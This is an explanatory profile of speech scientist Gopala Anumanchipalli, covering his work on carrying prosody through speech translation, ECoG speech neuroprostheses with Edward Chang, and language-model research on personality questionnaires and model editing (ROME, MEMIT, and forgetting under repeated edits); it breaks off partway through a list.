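# Gopala Anumanchipalli: from speech neuroprosthetics to language model research at Berkeley

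## Education, doctoral work on intonation, and career

Gopala Krishna Anumanchipalli is a speech scientist in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, where he leads the Berkeley Speech Group. He also has an appointment in neurological surgery at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He trained in speech synthesis, the production of artificial speech by computer, and is best known for helping to build speech neuroprostheses, devices that turn the brain activity of a person attempting to speak into text or sound.

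He has also co-written papers on large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Several are about whether a model stays reliable after someone alters the facts stored in it, a practice called model editing. He is involved mainly as a supervisor. His doctoral student Akshat Gupta is the first author of most of the editing papers, and Anumanchipalli is listed last, where computer scientists usually put the head of the group. This work overlaps a little with his speech research. His page on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, dates his first paper with Gupta to 2023 and also lists Gupta as a co-author of Sylber, a 2024 method for representing raw audio as syllables.

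### Degrees and appointments

Anumanchipalli earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Hyderabad, finishing in June 2008, according to UCSF's *Gopala Anumanchipalli, PhD*. He was already publishing on speech by then, and he co-wrote one of his 2008 papers with Alan Black of Carnegie Mellon University. His two doctoral advisers were Black and Luís Oliveira of INESC-ID, a research institute in Lisbon. Through a joint programme between Carnegie Mellon and Portuguese universities, he received two doctorates in June 2013, one in language and information technologies from Carnegie Mellon and one in electrical and computer engineering from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon.

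His thesis was on prosody, meaning the pitch, rhythm, loudness and phrasing of speech rather than its words. In his talk *Speech Translation*, given three months before he finished, Anumanchipalli (2013) called prosody a major part of speaking style and described his efforts to carry it from one language into another.

He then went to UCSF as a postdoctoral fellow with Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon who studies how the brain produces speech. The exact dates of the fellowship are unclear. UCSF lists it with the date May 2017, which is probably when it ended, since the other dates in the list are for completed degrees. Williams (2023), in *Can computers speak for us?*, a profile written for Berkeley, quotes him as saying the job interview was "about 10 years ago", so around the time of his doctorates. The earliest paper with Chang on his UCSF page is from 2016 and is about a way of filming the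 lips and tongue during brain recordings.

He was at Berkeley by 2022 and probably by 2021. UCSF gives no date for the appointment, but the curriculum vitae of one of his students, Jiachen Lian, lists Anumanchipalli as the teacher of a Berkeley course on audio signal processing in autumn 2022 and as the adviser for a doctorate that began in 2021. The earlier year is less certain because students sometimes find their adviser after they arrive.

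In 2025 his full title was Robert E. and Beverly A. Brooks Assistant Professor of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, according to Ellery in a University of California announcement. A UCSF page that includes a paper from September 2026 still lists him as an assistant professor at both universities. The biography may not have been updated along with the publication list, so the page does not rule out a recent promotion.

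### Carrying emphasis through translation

A 2012 study from his doctoral years addressed the loss of emphasis in speech translation. A speaker can stress *torch*, *handy* or *invention* in "the torch is a handy invention", and a listener takes something slightly different from each version. Speech translation systems of the period lost that difference because they chained together three programs: a recogniser turned speech into text, a translator turned the text into another language, and a synthesiser read the result aloud. The text kept the speaker's words but almost nothing of the delivery, so the synthesiser had to generate a pitch contour, the rise and fall of the voice over the sentence, from the translated words alone. It therefore gave all three versions the same contour.

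In *Intent Transfer in Speech-to-Speech Machine Translation*, Anumanchipalli, Oliveira and Black proposed passing a speaker's emphasis directly to the synthesiser instead of through the text. They dealt only with pitch, though speakers also emphasise a word by lengthening it, saying it louder or pausing near it.

To learn how emphasis in one language corresponds to emphasis in another, the researchers needed recordings of the same person saying the same things in both. None existed for English and Portuguese, so they made some. The text came from *UP*, the in-flight magazine of the Portuguese airline TAP, which prints its articles in both languages. A native Portuguese speaker fluent in English read 84 paragraphs, or 420 sentences, producing about an hour of speech in each language. He read each paragraph first in Portuguese and then in English, so that he would be likely to mean the same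 thing both times, but they did not tell him to stress the same words. For English and German, they used a much smaller set from another project, with 145 sentences and just under 12 minutes of speech per language.

The idea depends on emphasis falling on matching words in the two languages, which they checked before building anything. A linguist fluent in both languages marked the emphasised words in 75 of the English-Portuguese sentences, working on each language in separate sessions. Alignment software then paired the words of each sentence with their translations, giving 1,110 pairs. The Portuguese word was emphasised in 303 pairs, the English word in 336, and both in 145.

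Anumanchipalli and his co-authors describe this as a match of about 48% (145 out of 303). Measured against the English words, it is 43%. If emphasis fell independently in the two languages, about 92 pairs would match by chance, so the actual overlap is roughly one and a half times that. The tendency is real, but more than half of the emphasised words in either language had an unemphasised partner. Some of the mismatch comes from alignment errors and some from the reader's freedom to choose which words to stress. Some may also come from the linguist's inconsistency. People marking emphasis within a single language also disagree, and the researchers judged their figure to be worse than that level of agreement, but comparable.

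They also ran an automatic check, using software that estimates from pitch how likely each word is to carry an accent. From Portuguese to English, the counterpart of the most strongly accented source word was among the four most accented target words 66% of the time, a respectable score for sentences of around 20 words. From German to English the figure was only 33%, lower than four random picks would score in sentences of about nine words. The comparison with chance is rough, because the software discarded words it scored as probably unaccented, which could leave fewer than four candidates. The researchers suspected that German compounds lowered the score, because one stressed compound may correspond to several English words.

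The mapping itself works word by word. The researchers reduced the pitch movement over each word to four numbers: the height of its peak, its duration, the size of the movement, and its tilt, meaning how far it is a rise or a fall. They collected these numbers for aligned pairs of accented content words, leaving out function words such as articles, and fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the pairs. Such a model describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Given the four numbers *x* for a source word, the prediction for its translation is

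$$\hat{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(i\mid x)\left[\mu_i^{(y)}+C_i^{(yx)}\left(C_i^{(xx)}\right)^{-1}\left(x-\mu_i^{(x)}\right)\right]$$

where *M* is the number of clusters, the μ terms are the average source and target values in cluster *i*, and the *C* terms are covariances, which describe how the values vary together. Each cluster supplies its own straight-line rule for getting from source pitch to target pitch. The prediction averages these rules, giving more weight to the clusters that *x* probably belongs to. Black and two colleagues had earlier used the same technique for voice conversion, making one person's recorded speech sound like another's.

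The method handles each word without regard to its neighbours, so the predicted contour can be disjointed. The researchers therefore blended it with the synthesiser's default contour. After tuning on separate data, they gave the default a weight of 0.6 and the predicted contour 0.4. Function words kept the default entirely.

They tested on a held-out tenth of the sentences, comparing the synthetic pitch contours with those of the speaker's own recordings in the target language. The baseline was the same synthesiser working from text alone. Error is the root mean squared distance between the two contours. Correlation measures how closely they rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match.

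| Direction | Error, text only | Error, with source emphasis | Correlation, text only | Correlation, with source emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Portuguese | 17.60 | 16.59 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Portuguese to English | 15.90 | 15.30 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| English to German | 11.93 | 10.98 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| German to English | 10.27 | 10.17 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Anumanchipalli and colleagues concluded that the method was consistently effective in all language pairs. Error did fall in every pair, by amounts ranging from 8% for English to German down to 1% for German to English. But correlation got worse for English to German and did not change for German to English. Correlation is arguably the more important measure here, because emphasis lies more in the shape of the pitch contour than in its average height. Part of the drop in error may also be unrelated to emphasis, since averaging two imperfect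 predictions tends to reduce squared error anyway. A control using the pitch of an unrelated source sentence would have settled this, but the study did not include one. The German test set also had only around 15 sentences.

The most persuasive evidence comes from the torch sentence. The researchers recorded it in Portuguese three times, stressing a different word each time, and the English contours changed to follow the stress. But they ran no listening test, so nobody knows whether an English speaker would have heard the emphasis. They also left for later how well the method works when the recogniser or the translator makes mistakes, as both often did in 2012.

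### The turn to neuroscience and the Berkeley Speech Group

Much of this doctoral work consisted of fitting statistics to the observable features of speech. Anumanchipalli's stated reason for leaving it for neuroscience, according to Williams, was that speech programs were held back by how little anyone knew about the way the brain processes and forms language. He also remembered asking in his interview with Chang whether people who had lost their speech would ever speak again. "It seemed like a real moonshot at the time," he said. He was recalling this ten years later, when the answer had turned out to be partly yes, and Williams, writing a publicity profile, had every reason to make his career look purposeful. Still, his interest in impaired speech does go back to his doctoral years, as dblp lists him as first author of a 2012 paper on detecting disordered voices from recordings.

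At Berkeley his group works on most parts of spoken language technology. One large project is on detecting dysfluency, the repeated, stretched, dropped or substituted sounds that occur in stuttering and in several brain diseases. Lian, who led much of it, reports that software from the project is in use at UCSF's dyslexia centre and is due to go into Californian elementary schools. Other students synthesise speech from vocal tract movements instead of text. One project measures these movements with magnetic resonance imaging, and another uses muscle sensors worn as a necklace. A 2025 real-time voice conversion system builds on the same way of encoding speech. In 2023 Anumanchipalli was also developing voice banking for people with progressive diseases such as ALS, so that a speaking device could later use their own voice instead of a generic one. The group also has smaller projects on gender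 in the voice and on transcribing guitar music.

In September 2026, Vonk, Lian and colleagues applied the dysfluency work to a degenerative disease that attacks speech and language, in *Artificial intelligence-based speech error detection to differentiate primary progressive aphasia variants*. Patients with the nonfluent form of the disease have trouble producing sounds, while those with the logopenic form tend to choose the wrong ones. Even specialists find it hard to tell the two apart, but the distinction matters because the logopenic form usually comes from Alzheimer's disease and the nonfluent form from a different kind of degeneration. Ordinary speech recognisers are little help here, as in translation, because they are designed to recover the intended words and so remove the errors that a clinician wants to hear.

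The Berkeley software instead transcribes the sounds a person actually made, lines them up with the text they were reading aloud, and counts the differences by type. The researchers applied it to recordings of 40 patients with each form and 24 healthy people. Nonfluent patients made more errors than logopenic patients on all eight measures that occurred often enough to analyse. The team then trained two kinds of classifier on these error counts to sort patients into the two forms, and tested them on patients left out of the training. The better one reached an area under the curve of 0.798, which means that in a random pair with one patient of each form, it would rank the two correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

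Vonk and colleagues write that the system "accurately distinguished" the two forms. That description is generous, because the test group had only about 28 patients and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.625 to 0.972. The other classifier scored 0.699, with an interval that includes chance. After adjustment for age, education and severity of disease, none of the software's measures differed significantly between logopenic patients and healthy people. Anumanchipalli is the second-to-last of the 15 authors. His laboratory produced the software, and UCSF's memory clinic provided the patients and their diagnoses.

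## Turning brain activity into speech, 2019 to 2025

Anumanchipalli's work on speech neuroprostheses centres on four studies, all with Chang. The first, from 2019, had five participants, who could still talk. The other three each had a single participant, who was paralysed and could not talk.

All four relied on electrocorticography (ECoG), which records electrical activity with electrodes laid on the surface of the brain. The electrodes covered areas involved in speech, especially the strip of cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. A brainstem stroke can cut this strip off from the muscles without damaging the cortex. But when the work began, it was unclear whether the strip's signals would still be usable after years without speech.

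### 2019: movements first, then sound

Anumanchipalli and Josh Chartier, a graduate student in Chang's laboratory, were joint first authors of the *Nature* paper *Speech synthesis from neural decoding of spoken sentences*, and Chang was the senior author. The participants were epilepsy patients who had temporary electrodes in their heads to help doctors find the source of their seizures before surgery. According to UCSF's *Synthetic Speech Generated from Brain Recordings* (2019), they read several hundred sentences aloud while the researchers recorded their brain activity.

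Earlier systems had tried to turn brain activity directly into sound, with limited success. Anumanchipalli and Chartier had recently found that the brain's speech centres encode movements of the mouth and throat and do not directly represent the resulting sounds, and they thought this explained the earlier difficulties. They therefore split the task between two neural networks. The first turned brain activity into movements of a virtual vocal tract, a computer model of the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. The second turned those movements into sound resembling the participant's own voice.

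To train the first network, the researchers needed brain activity paired with movements, but they had recorded only brain activity and sound. They estimated the movements from the sound recordings, using what linguists know about how people form each sound. The method therefore required a participant who could speak aloud.

The extra step helps because the relation between movement and sound is complicated. A single network going straight to sound has to learn both that relation and the brain's code. With two networks, the first only has to recover what the brain area encodes, which is easier, and the second handles the acoustics. This should help most when data are scarce, as they are with patients awaiting surgery, and the researchers found that the movement step improved the speech even with limited data. Anumanchipalli, Chartier and Chang reported robust decoding from as little as 25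 minutes of training recordings in *Intelligible speech synthesis from neural decoding of spoken sentences*, a 2018 preprint of the work. Chethan Pandarinath, a biomedical engineer outside the team, also thought the two stages had greatly improved the result, according to Cosmos' *Scientists create speech synthesiser that decodes brain neural impulses*.

Hundreds of people recruited online then listened to the synthetic speech. Choosing from lists of 25 words, they identified 69% of the words correctly and transcribed 43% of the sentences perfectly. With 50 words to choose from, the figures fell to 47% and 21%. Physics World reports a higher figure, that 82 of 101 sentences had at least one perfect transcript, but this counts a sentence as a success even if every other listener got it wrong. All these scores depend on the word lists, and listeners would presumably have understood less without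 them, as in ordinary conversation.

Chartier said the system preserved the rhythm and intonation of speech well but blurred abrupt sounds such as *b* and *p*. Anumanchipalli had studied rhythm and intonation as a doctoral student. Two smaller results suggested that the approach might one day work for people without a voice. The system, trained on one participant's audible speech, still produced intelligible speech when that person mouthed sentences silently. The neural code for movements also overlapped enough between people that the researchers could adapt one participant's virtual vocal tract to another's brain activity.

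### 2021: fifty words from a paralysed man

In *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria*, Moses, Metzger and colleagues (2021) applied the method to someone who could not speak. Anumanchipalli was the fourth of 13 authors, after three joint lead authors. The participant was a 36-year-old man who had had a brainstem stroke at 20. He could grunt and moan but not form words, and he typed about five correct words a minute by moving his head. Surgeons placed a sheet of 128 electrodes on his brain in February 2019.

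The team now aimed to produce text instead of synthetic speech, with a vocabulary of 50 words. Over 48 sessions, they collected 22 hours of recordings while he tried to say these words one at a time. In the finished system, one network detected when he was trying to speak. A second used brain activity from one second before to three seconds after the start of each attempt to assign a probability to each of the 50 words. A language model then helped choose the most plausible sentence and could revise earlier words as later ones came in.

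The usual measure of success in this field is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}\times 100\%$$

where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number left out, *I* the number wrongly added, and *N* the number of words the person meant to say. If someone tries to say "Why would they come to me" and the screen shows "Why would they have to be", two words of six are wrong and the rate is 33%.

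The system decoded the man's sentences at 15.2 words a minute, with a median word error rate of 25.6%. Without the language model the error rate was 60.5%, so much of the accuracy came from patterns in English rather than his brain signals. The signals still carried information, since the system correctly identified 47% of the single words he attempted without sentence context, compared with 2% for guessing. They also stayed stable over 81 weeks without regular recalibration, which showed that, at least in his case, they had survived years without speech.

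The system's 50-word vocabulary was too small for most conversations, and the 50 test sentences used only those words. The participant could not use the system on his own, because a connector passed through his scalp to a cable and needed careful handling. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (Metzger, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which Anumanchipalli co-authored, achieved a larger vocabulary by having a paralysed person spell words out instead.

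### 2023: learning to decode a voice nobody could record

The next participant, Ann, had taught high school mathematics in Canada until a stroke in 2005, according to UCSF's *How artificial intelligence gave paralyzed woman her voice back* (2023). She was 47 when she joined the trial and communicated at about 14 words a minute with a head-tracking device. In September 2022 surgeons implanted 253 electrodes, spaced more closely than in the earlier study. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2023) describes using the implant to produce text, an audible voice and an animated face. Anumanchipalli was second to last of the paper's 15 authors, and Chang was last.

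Ann read a sentence on a screen and then silently tried to say it. This gave the researchers brain activity and the intended words, but no sound, so they could not tell which moment of activity belonged to which part of the sentence. In the 2021 study the man had attempted one word at a time during training, which made the problem easier. For fluent sentences they borrowed a method from speech recognition called connectionist temporal classification. It trains a network on the order of the speech sounds without requiring their timing. The network gives a probability to each sound at every time step, and training raises the total probability of all the timings that would produce the right sequence:

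$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\in A(y)}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(\pi_t\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the recorded brain activity, *y* is the correct sequence of sounds, and *A(y)* is the set of ways to spread that sequence over *T* time steps. Each way, π, assigns a sound to every step. The word *was* has three sounds, and holding either the first or the last for two steps counts as correct.

That was enough for text, but training the network to produce a voice also required target audio. The researchers used a hired speaker for some sentences and text-to-speech software for the rest. A pretrained model called HuBERT converted these recordings into sequences drawn from 100 basic speech units, and the network learned to predict the units from Ann's brain activity. Another program turned the predicted units into audio. After the sessions, the researchers used a short recording from before Ann's stroke to convert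 the audio into a voice resembling her own.

This design dropped the explicit movement step used in 2019 between brain activity and voice, but the premise behind that step held up. Electrodes that responded to sounds made with the lips also responded when Ann tried to pucker her lips, and the same was true for the tongue, so her cortex still encoded movements 18 years after the stroke.

For text, she reached a median of 78 words a minute, with a word error rate of 25.5% and a vocabulary of 1,024 words. The error rate was almost the same as in 2021, at five times the speed and with 20 times the vocabulary. About 45% of the sentences had no errors. The speed counts only the time she spent trying to speak, not the wait for the text to appear. She left a short pause between words to make decoding easier.

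The language model may have had an unfair advantage. The researchers trained it on 18,284 sentences from tweets and film scripts, and picked the test sentences from a subset of the same collection. By their own description, its training text therefore included the test sentences, though the network decoding Ann's brain activity had not been trained on them. Without a language model or fixed vocabulary, that network got 29.4% of the individual speech sounds wrong, compared with 18.5% for the whole system. So the brain signals contributed more to the result than in 2021, but it is hard to tell how low the word error rate would be for sentences new to both the network and the language model.

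The voice was harder to follow than the text. Listeners' transcripts had a word error rate of 8% for a set of 50 stock phrases, 28% for a set of 529 sentences and 54% for the 1,024-word set. The voice was therefore dependable for phrases Ann might use every day but poor for general conversation. The face had a similar limit. With the largest vocabulary, viewers who watched a silent clip and chose between two sentences picked the right one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

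Most of these tests used sentences the researchers had chosen. Metzger and colleagues also let Ann say whatever she wanted. They report that the system still worked, but give no error rate for this free speech. They list having only one participant as a limitation and call for tests on people with other kinds of paralysis.

### 2025: a voice that keeps up with the speaker

The 2023 system did not produce a voice until it had decoded a whole sentence, which caused a delay of about eight seconds. This was partly because its network read each stretch of brain activity both forwards and backwards, so it could not start decoding until the stretch ended. In 2025 the team replaced this network with a recurrent neural network transducer, which speech recognisers use for live transcription. At each step, a transducer either produces the next piece of output or waits, depending on the signal so far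 and its previous output.

In *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran this in steps of 80 milliseconds. It was the first paper in the series to list Anumanchipalli last, after 15 other authors, and he and Chang were the principal investigators. The lead authors, Kaylo Littlejohn and Cheol Jun Cho, were doctoral students at Berkeley. Ann was again the participant, and the team again used text-to-speech software to supply the missing audio, this time with a live output voice modelled on her own.

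Anumanchipalli told Ellery that the first sound now came within about a second of when Ann began trying to speak. The earlier eight-second delay was for a full sentence, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the change is large either way. He also said that Ann could keep speaking without interruption. Littlejohn and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the models achieved indefinite continuous decoding offline, on recorded data.

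Ellery writes that the faster system was as accurate as the earlier one. If the earlier system is the 2023 voice, that accuracy is modest for open conversation, since listeners got more than half of its words wrong with the largest vocabulary. The same method worked on data from penetrating electrodes and from sensors on the face that measure muscle activity, which suggests it does not depend on ECoG.

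Anumanchipalli also said that researchers do not always know whether a large AI system is learning or just matching patterns and repeating parts of its training data. A decoder trained on a limited set of words could score well by recognising each one as a whole, and would then fail on new words. So the team tested its decoder on 26 words missing from its training vocabulary, the code words of the NATO phonetic alphabet, such as "Alpha" and "Bravo". He said it did well, which showed that it was "learning the building blocks of sound or voice".

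This test is sensible but narrow. A system that only recognised whole words could not pass it, but the code words are new combinations of ordinary English sounds, so success shows only that the decoder can recombine sounds it has learned, in one speaker. Although the words were new to the model, Ann had attempted them many times in the 2023 study, for a separate test of how stable her signals were. She may therefore have produced them more consistently than words she had never practised.

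Ann told the team that the streaming voice felt more under her control than the earlier system. Littlejohn described decoding tone, pitch and loudness from brain activity as "ongoing work", so in 2025 the voice still largely lacked the prosody that Anumanchipalli had tried to preserve in translation in 2012.

### Do these devices read minds?

A machine that turns brain activity into words raises privacy concerns. Cho answered for the team in 2025 that the device picks up signals on their way to the muscles, "after a thought has happened" and after the person has decided what to say. The experiments fit this description. In 2023 the researchers asked Ann to try as hard as she could to move her mouth, and they distinguished this from imagining speech.

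But Cho was describing what the team trained its decoder to find, and the signals may contain more. A study in the journal *Cell*, reported in Michigan Public's *These brain implants speak your mind* (2025), found that speech implants can pick up a person's inner monologue. That could be useful, since imagining words takes less effort than trying to say them. It also means that whether an implant separates attempted speech from private speech depends partly on how engineers build the decoder. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, called the prospect "unsettling" in WBHM's *These brain implants speak your mind* and said that protections for mental privacy were lagging behind the technology.

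### Penetrating electrodes and the results of 2026

Other groups place electrodes in the brain tissue, where they can record individual nerve cells. The most accurate results so far come from the University of California, Davis. Its 2024 paper, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, reports on a man with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. With 256 electrodes and less than two hours of training data, he reached 90.2% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. With more data, accuracy rose to 97.5% and stayed there beyond eight months. Ann's decoder, trained on about 20 hours of data, had an error rate ten times as high.

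| Study | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses and colleagues | 128, surface | 50 | 25.6% |
| Metzger and colleagues | 253, surface | 1,024 | 25.5% |
| *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* | 256, penetrating | 125,000 | 2.5% |

The two participants differed in their remaining speech as well as their electrodes. The man at Davis had severe dysarthria, meaning that he could still speak but very unclearly, while Ann had not spoken intelligibly for 18 years. An August 2026 review, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, also lists an earlier system that, like the one at Davis, had penetrating electrodes and a 125,000-word vocabulary. Its error rate was 23.8%, close to that of Ann's system, though its vocabulary was much larger than hers. Penetrating electrodes therefore cannot explain all of the improvement seen at Davis,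 and better software or the man's remaining speech may have contributed.

The Davis group also developed a system that streams a synthetic voice. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), which appeared about two months after the Berkeley and UCSF paper, describes how the system let a man with ALS hear the voice as he tried to speak.

By 2026, the gap was even wider in everyday use. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a *Nature Medicine* study in which Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used his implant daily for two years. He used it at home without researchers running the system, according to *Brain Implant Helps ALS Patient Speak Again* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The evidence in Anumanchipalli's three studies with paralysed participants comes mostly from sessions that researchers ran.

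*Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, a 2026 study, used surface electrodes to decode attempted arm and face movements in three people, each with one ECoG implant. Participants also controlled an avatar by attempting speech and gestures at the same time. The sample was small, but each of the earlier results came from only one paralysed person.

Commercial developers are working to eliminate the connector through the scalp that kept the 2021 participant from using his device alone. In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease had spoken in real time through a fully implanted device with penetrating electrodes. She chose her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone. She is the only participant the company has so far reported speaking with the device.

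## The move to language models and the damage done by repeated edits

Anumanchipalli began working on language models in 2023, while the studies with Ann were still under way. Gupta started his doctorate under him that August, according to Gupta's curriculum vitae, and their first joint paper followed in September. Gupta had taken a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon with Alan Black, one of Anumanchipalli's doctoral advisers, and had worked with Black on recognising what a speaker wants in languages with few recordings. He then spent two years in JPMorgan's AI research group, mostly extracting information from financial text.

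Their papers on model editing began to appear in 2024, while the group's speech research continued. The ACL Anthology also lists Anumanchipalli as a middle author on two language model papers with a group around Kurt Keutzer and Amir Gholami. *LLM2LLM* describes using one model to write extra training examples for another, based on the questions the second model gets wrong. *TinyAgent* describes models small enough to operate a laptop's software without a connection to a data centre.

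Anumanchipalli does not appear to have explained publicly why his lab took up language models. Gupta probably brought at least the first topic with him, since he had published on it before he arrived. Anumanchipalli also does not appear to have made any public statement about AI safety, risk or regulation.

### Personality questionnaires for language models

That first topic was whether personality questionnaires give reliable results on language models. By 2023 several research groups had given models questionnaires written for people and reported the scores as the models' personalities. Most measured the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The test-taker rates statements such as "I am the life of the party" on a five-point scale from very accurate to very inaccurate.

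Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) had cast doubt on this in May, when Gupta was still at JPMorgan, in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*. One of the models they tested, GPT-NeoX-20B, chose "very accurate", the first option on the list, for 99% of the statements. People choose it about 15% of the time. The model's scores still looked ordinary because some statements count towards a trait and others against it, so giving the same answer throughout produces a score near the middle. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the model's openness score went from 3.38 to 2.62. The two scores add up to six, as they would if the model had picked the first option both times.

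The September paper extended the test to models trained for conversation. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) tested ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 with 300 statements, 60 for each trait. They took three wordings of the questions from three earlier studies. The first gave lettered options, the second gave numbered ones, and the third just asked for a number from 1 to 5. Other researchers had considered each wording suitable, so a model with a measurable personality should score about the same on all three. Gupta and his co-authors also ran every wording with the scale reversed, which studies of people have found makes no difference to the results.

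ChatGPT's score for extroversion was 4.57 with the first wording, 3.22 with the second and 2.47 with the third. Its neuroticism score fell in almost the same way, from 4.27 to 3.20 to 2.52, and so did its scores for openness and conscientiousness. So the wording affected the score much more than the trait did. Reversing the scale in the third wording raised the extroversion score from 2.47 to 3.60.

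The researchers then used a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether two sets of scores could plausibly come from the same distribution. The scores differed significantly in 29 of 30 comparisons for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for the Llama models. Half of these comparisons were supposed to test the order of the options. But according to the methods section, they compared the three reversed wordings with one another, which would only test the wording again, though this may be an error in the description. The scores themselves show that the order mattered, at least for ChatGPT.

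Safdari and colleagues had earlier checked the questionnaires with standard statistics from psychology and found them valid and reliable. Those statistics require a population of test-takers, which the group had created by asking a single model to play many characters. Gupta and colleagues objected that this is like having one person take the test repeatedly in different roles. They also questioned whether a language model can predict its own behaviour at all, an ability that self-assessment depends on. They advised against using the questionnaires but offered no replacement.

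The models in the paper date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The result also doesn't show whether those models behaved in consistent ways that another kind of test could have measured.

### How model editing works

The editing papers also test a method that other researchers had reported as working. A language model learns facts during training, but it learns some of them wrongly, and others go out of date. Retraining it for each correction would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to change a single fact by altering a few of the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

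A typical exercise is to take a model that completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" and make it answer "Paris". Researchers like to use false facts because the model cannot already know them, so any success must come from the edit. They usually apply three tests:

- The model should give the new answer to the sentence used for the edit. This is called reliability or efficacy.
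- It should also give the new answer when the question is worded differently, which is called generalisation.
- Its other facts should stay as they were, including closely related ones such as the locations of other towers. This is called locality or specificity.

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

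The researchers ran 1,000 factual sentences through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran each sentence normally, then with random noise added to the subject's name, and then with the same noise and one internal vector restored to its value from the normal run. The noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for the feed-forward networks and 1.6 points for attention. Meng and his co-authors concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve the model's stored facts about a subject.

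They therefore treated one of these networks as a store of keys and values. A feed-forward network multiplies its input by two matrices, one after the other. The output of the first stage serves as a key that identifies the subject. The second matrix, *W*, turns this key into a value, a vector that carries facts about the subject to the rest of the model. An edit has three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The researchers put about 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, record the first stage's output at the last token of the name, and average the results. This average is the key, *k*<sub>\*</sub>.
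2. **Find the value.** Leaving all the weights alone, they search for a vector *v*<sub>\*</sub> that makes the model state the new fact when it replaces the network's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower after it moves to Paris.
3. **Change the matrix.** They alter *W* so that the key now produces the new value, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

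The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W}=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

*W* is the original matrix and *Ŵ* is the edited one. The matrix *C* describes how keys ordinarily vary together. It equals *KKᵀ*, where the columns of *K* are existing keys. The researchers estimate *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text. *C*<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse, and the superscript *T* turns a column of numbers into a row. The vector Λ is the difference between the value the researchers want for the key and the value the matrix currently gives, divided by a scaling number. The change to *W* is therefore one column multiplied by one row. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, which is where the method gets its name.

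Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*<sub>\*</sub> gives exactly *v*<sub>\*</sub>, because the scaling number cancels out. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by Λ times the number (*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>\*</sub>)*ᵀk*, which measures how much the two keys overlap. For unrelated subjects, this number should be close to zero but will rarely be exactly zero, so even a good edit slightly disturbs other facts.

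Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 facts in question form, and GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

ROME's successor, MEMIT, came from several of the same researchers later in 2022 and can insert many facts at once. It computes the vector each fact needs at the last of several consecutive middle layers, then changes those layers in turn. Each change closes part of the remaining gap, so no single matrix has to change much. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) explain in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* that MEMIT also relaxes ROME's requirement that the new key give exactly the new value, and uses the best overall fit instead.

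### Hundreds of edits to one model

Keeping a model up to date by editing it would take thousands of edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested what happens as edits accumulate in GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-weight GPT-J. They compared ROME and MEMIT with MEND, in which a second network generates the weight changes, and with a restricted form of fine-tuning (ordinary further training).

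They took their facts from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that Meng's group had created. They had first considered the question-form facts behind ROME's 99.8% score. But after a successful edit in question form, the model failed to produce the new fact about 70% of the time when asked to complete a sentence instead, so ROME's score was partly due to the earlier test's narrow definition of success. For example, after they changed Martha Neumark's birth date to 1904, the model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

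The researchers drew four random samples of 1,000 facts, with no subject appearing twice, and made the edits one at a time to the same model. For MEMIT on GPT-J they extended a sample to 2,000. As they went along, they measured four things:

- **Success of each new edit.** They applied the three usual tests, counting an edit as successful if the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one. This is a lenient standard, since the model might still prefer some third answer.
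- **Memory of earlier edits.** They went back every ten edits and checked how many of the previous ones still held.
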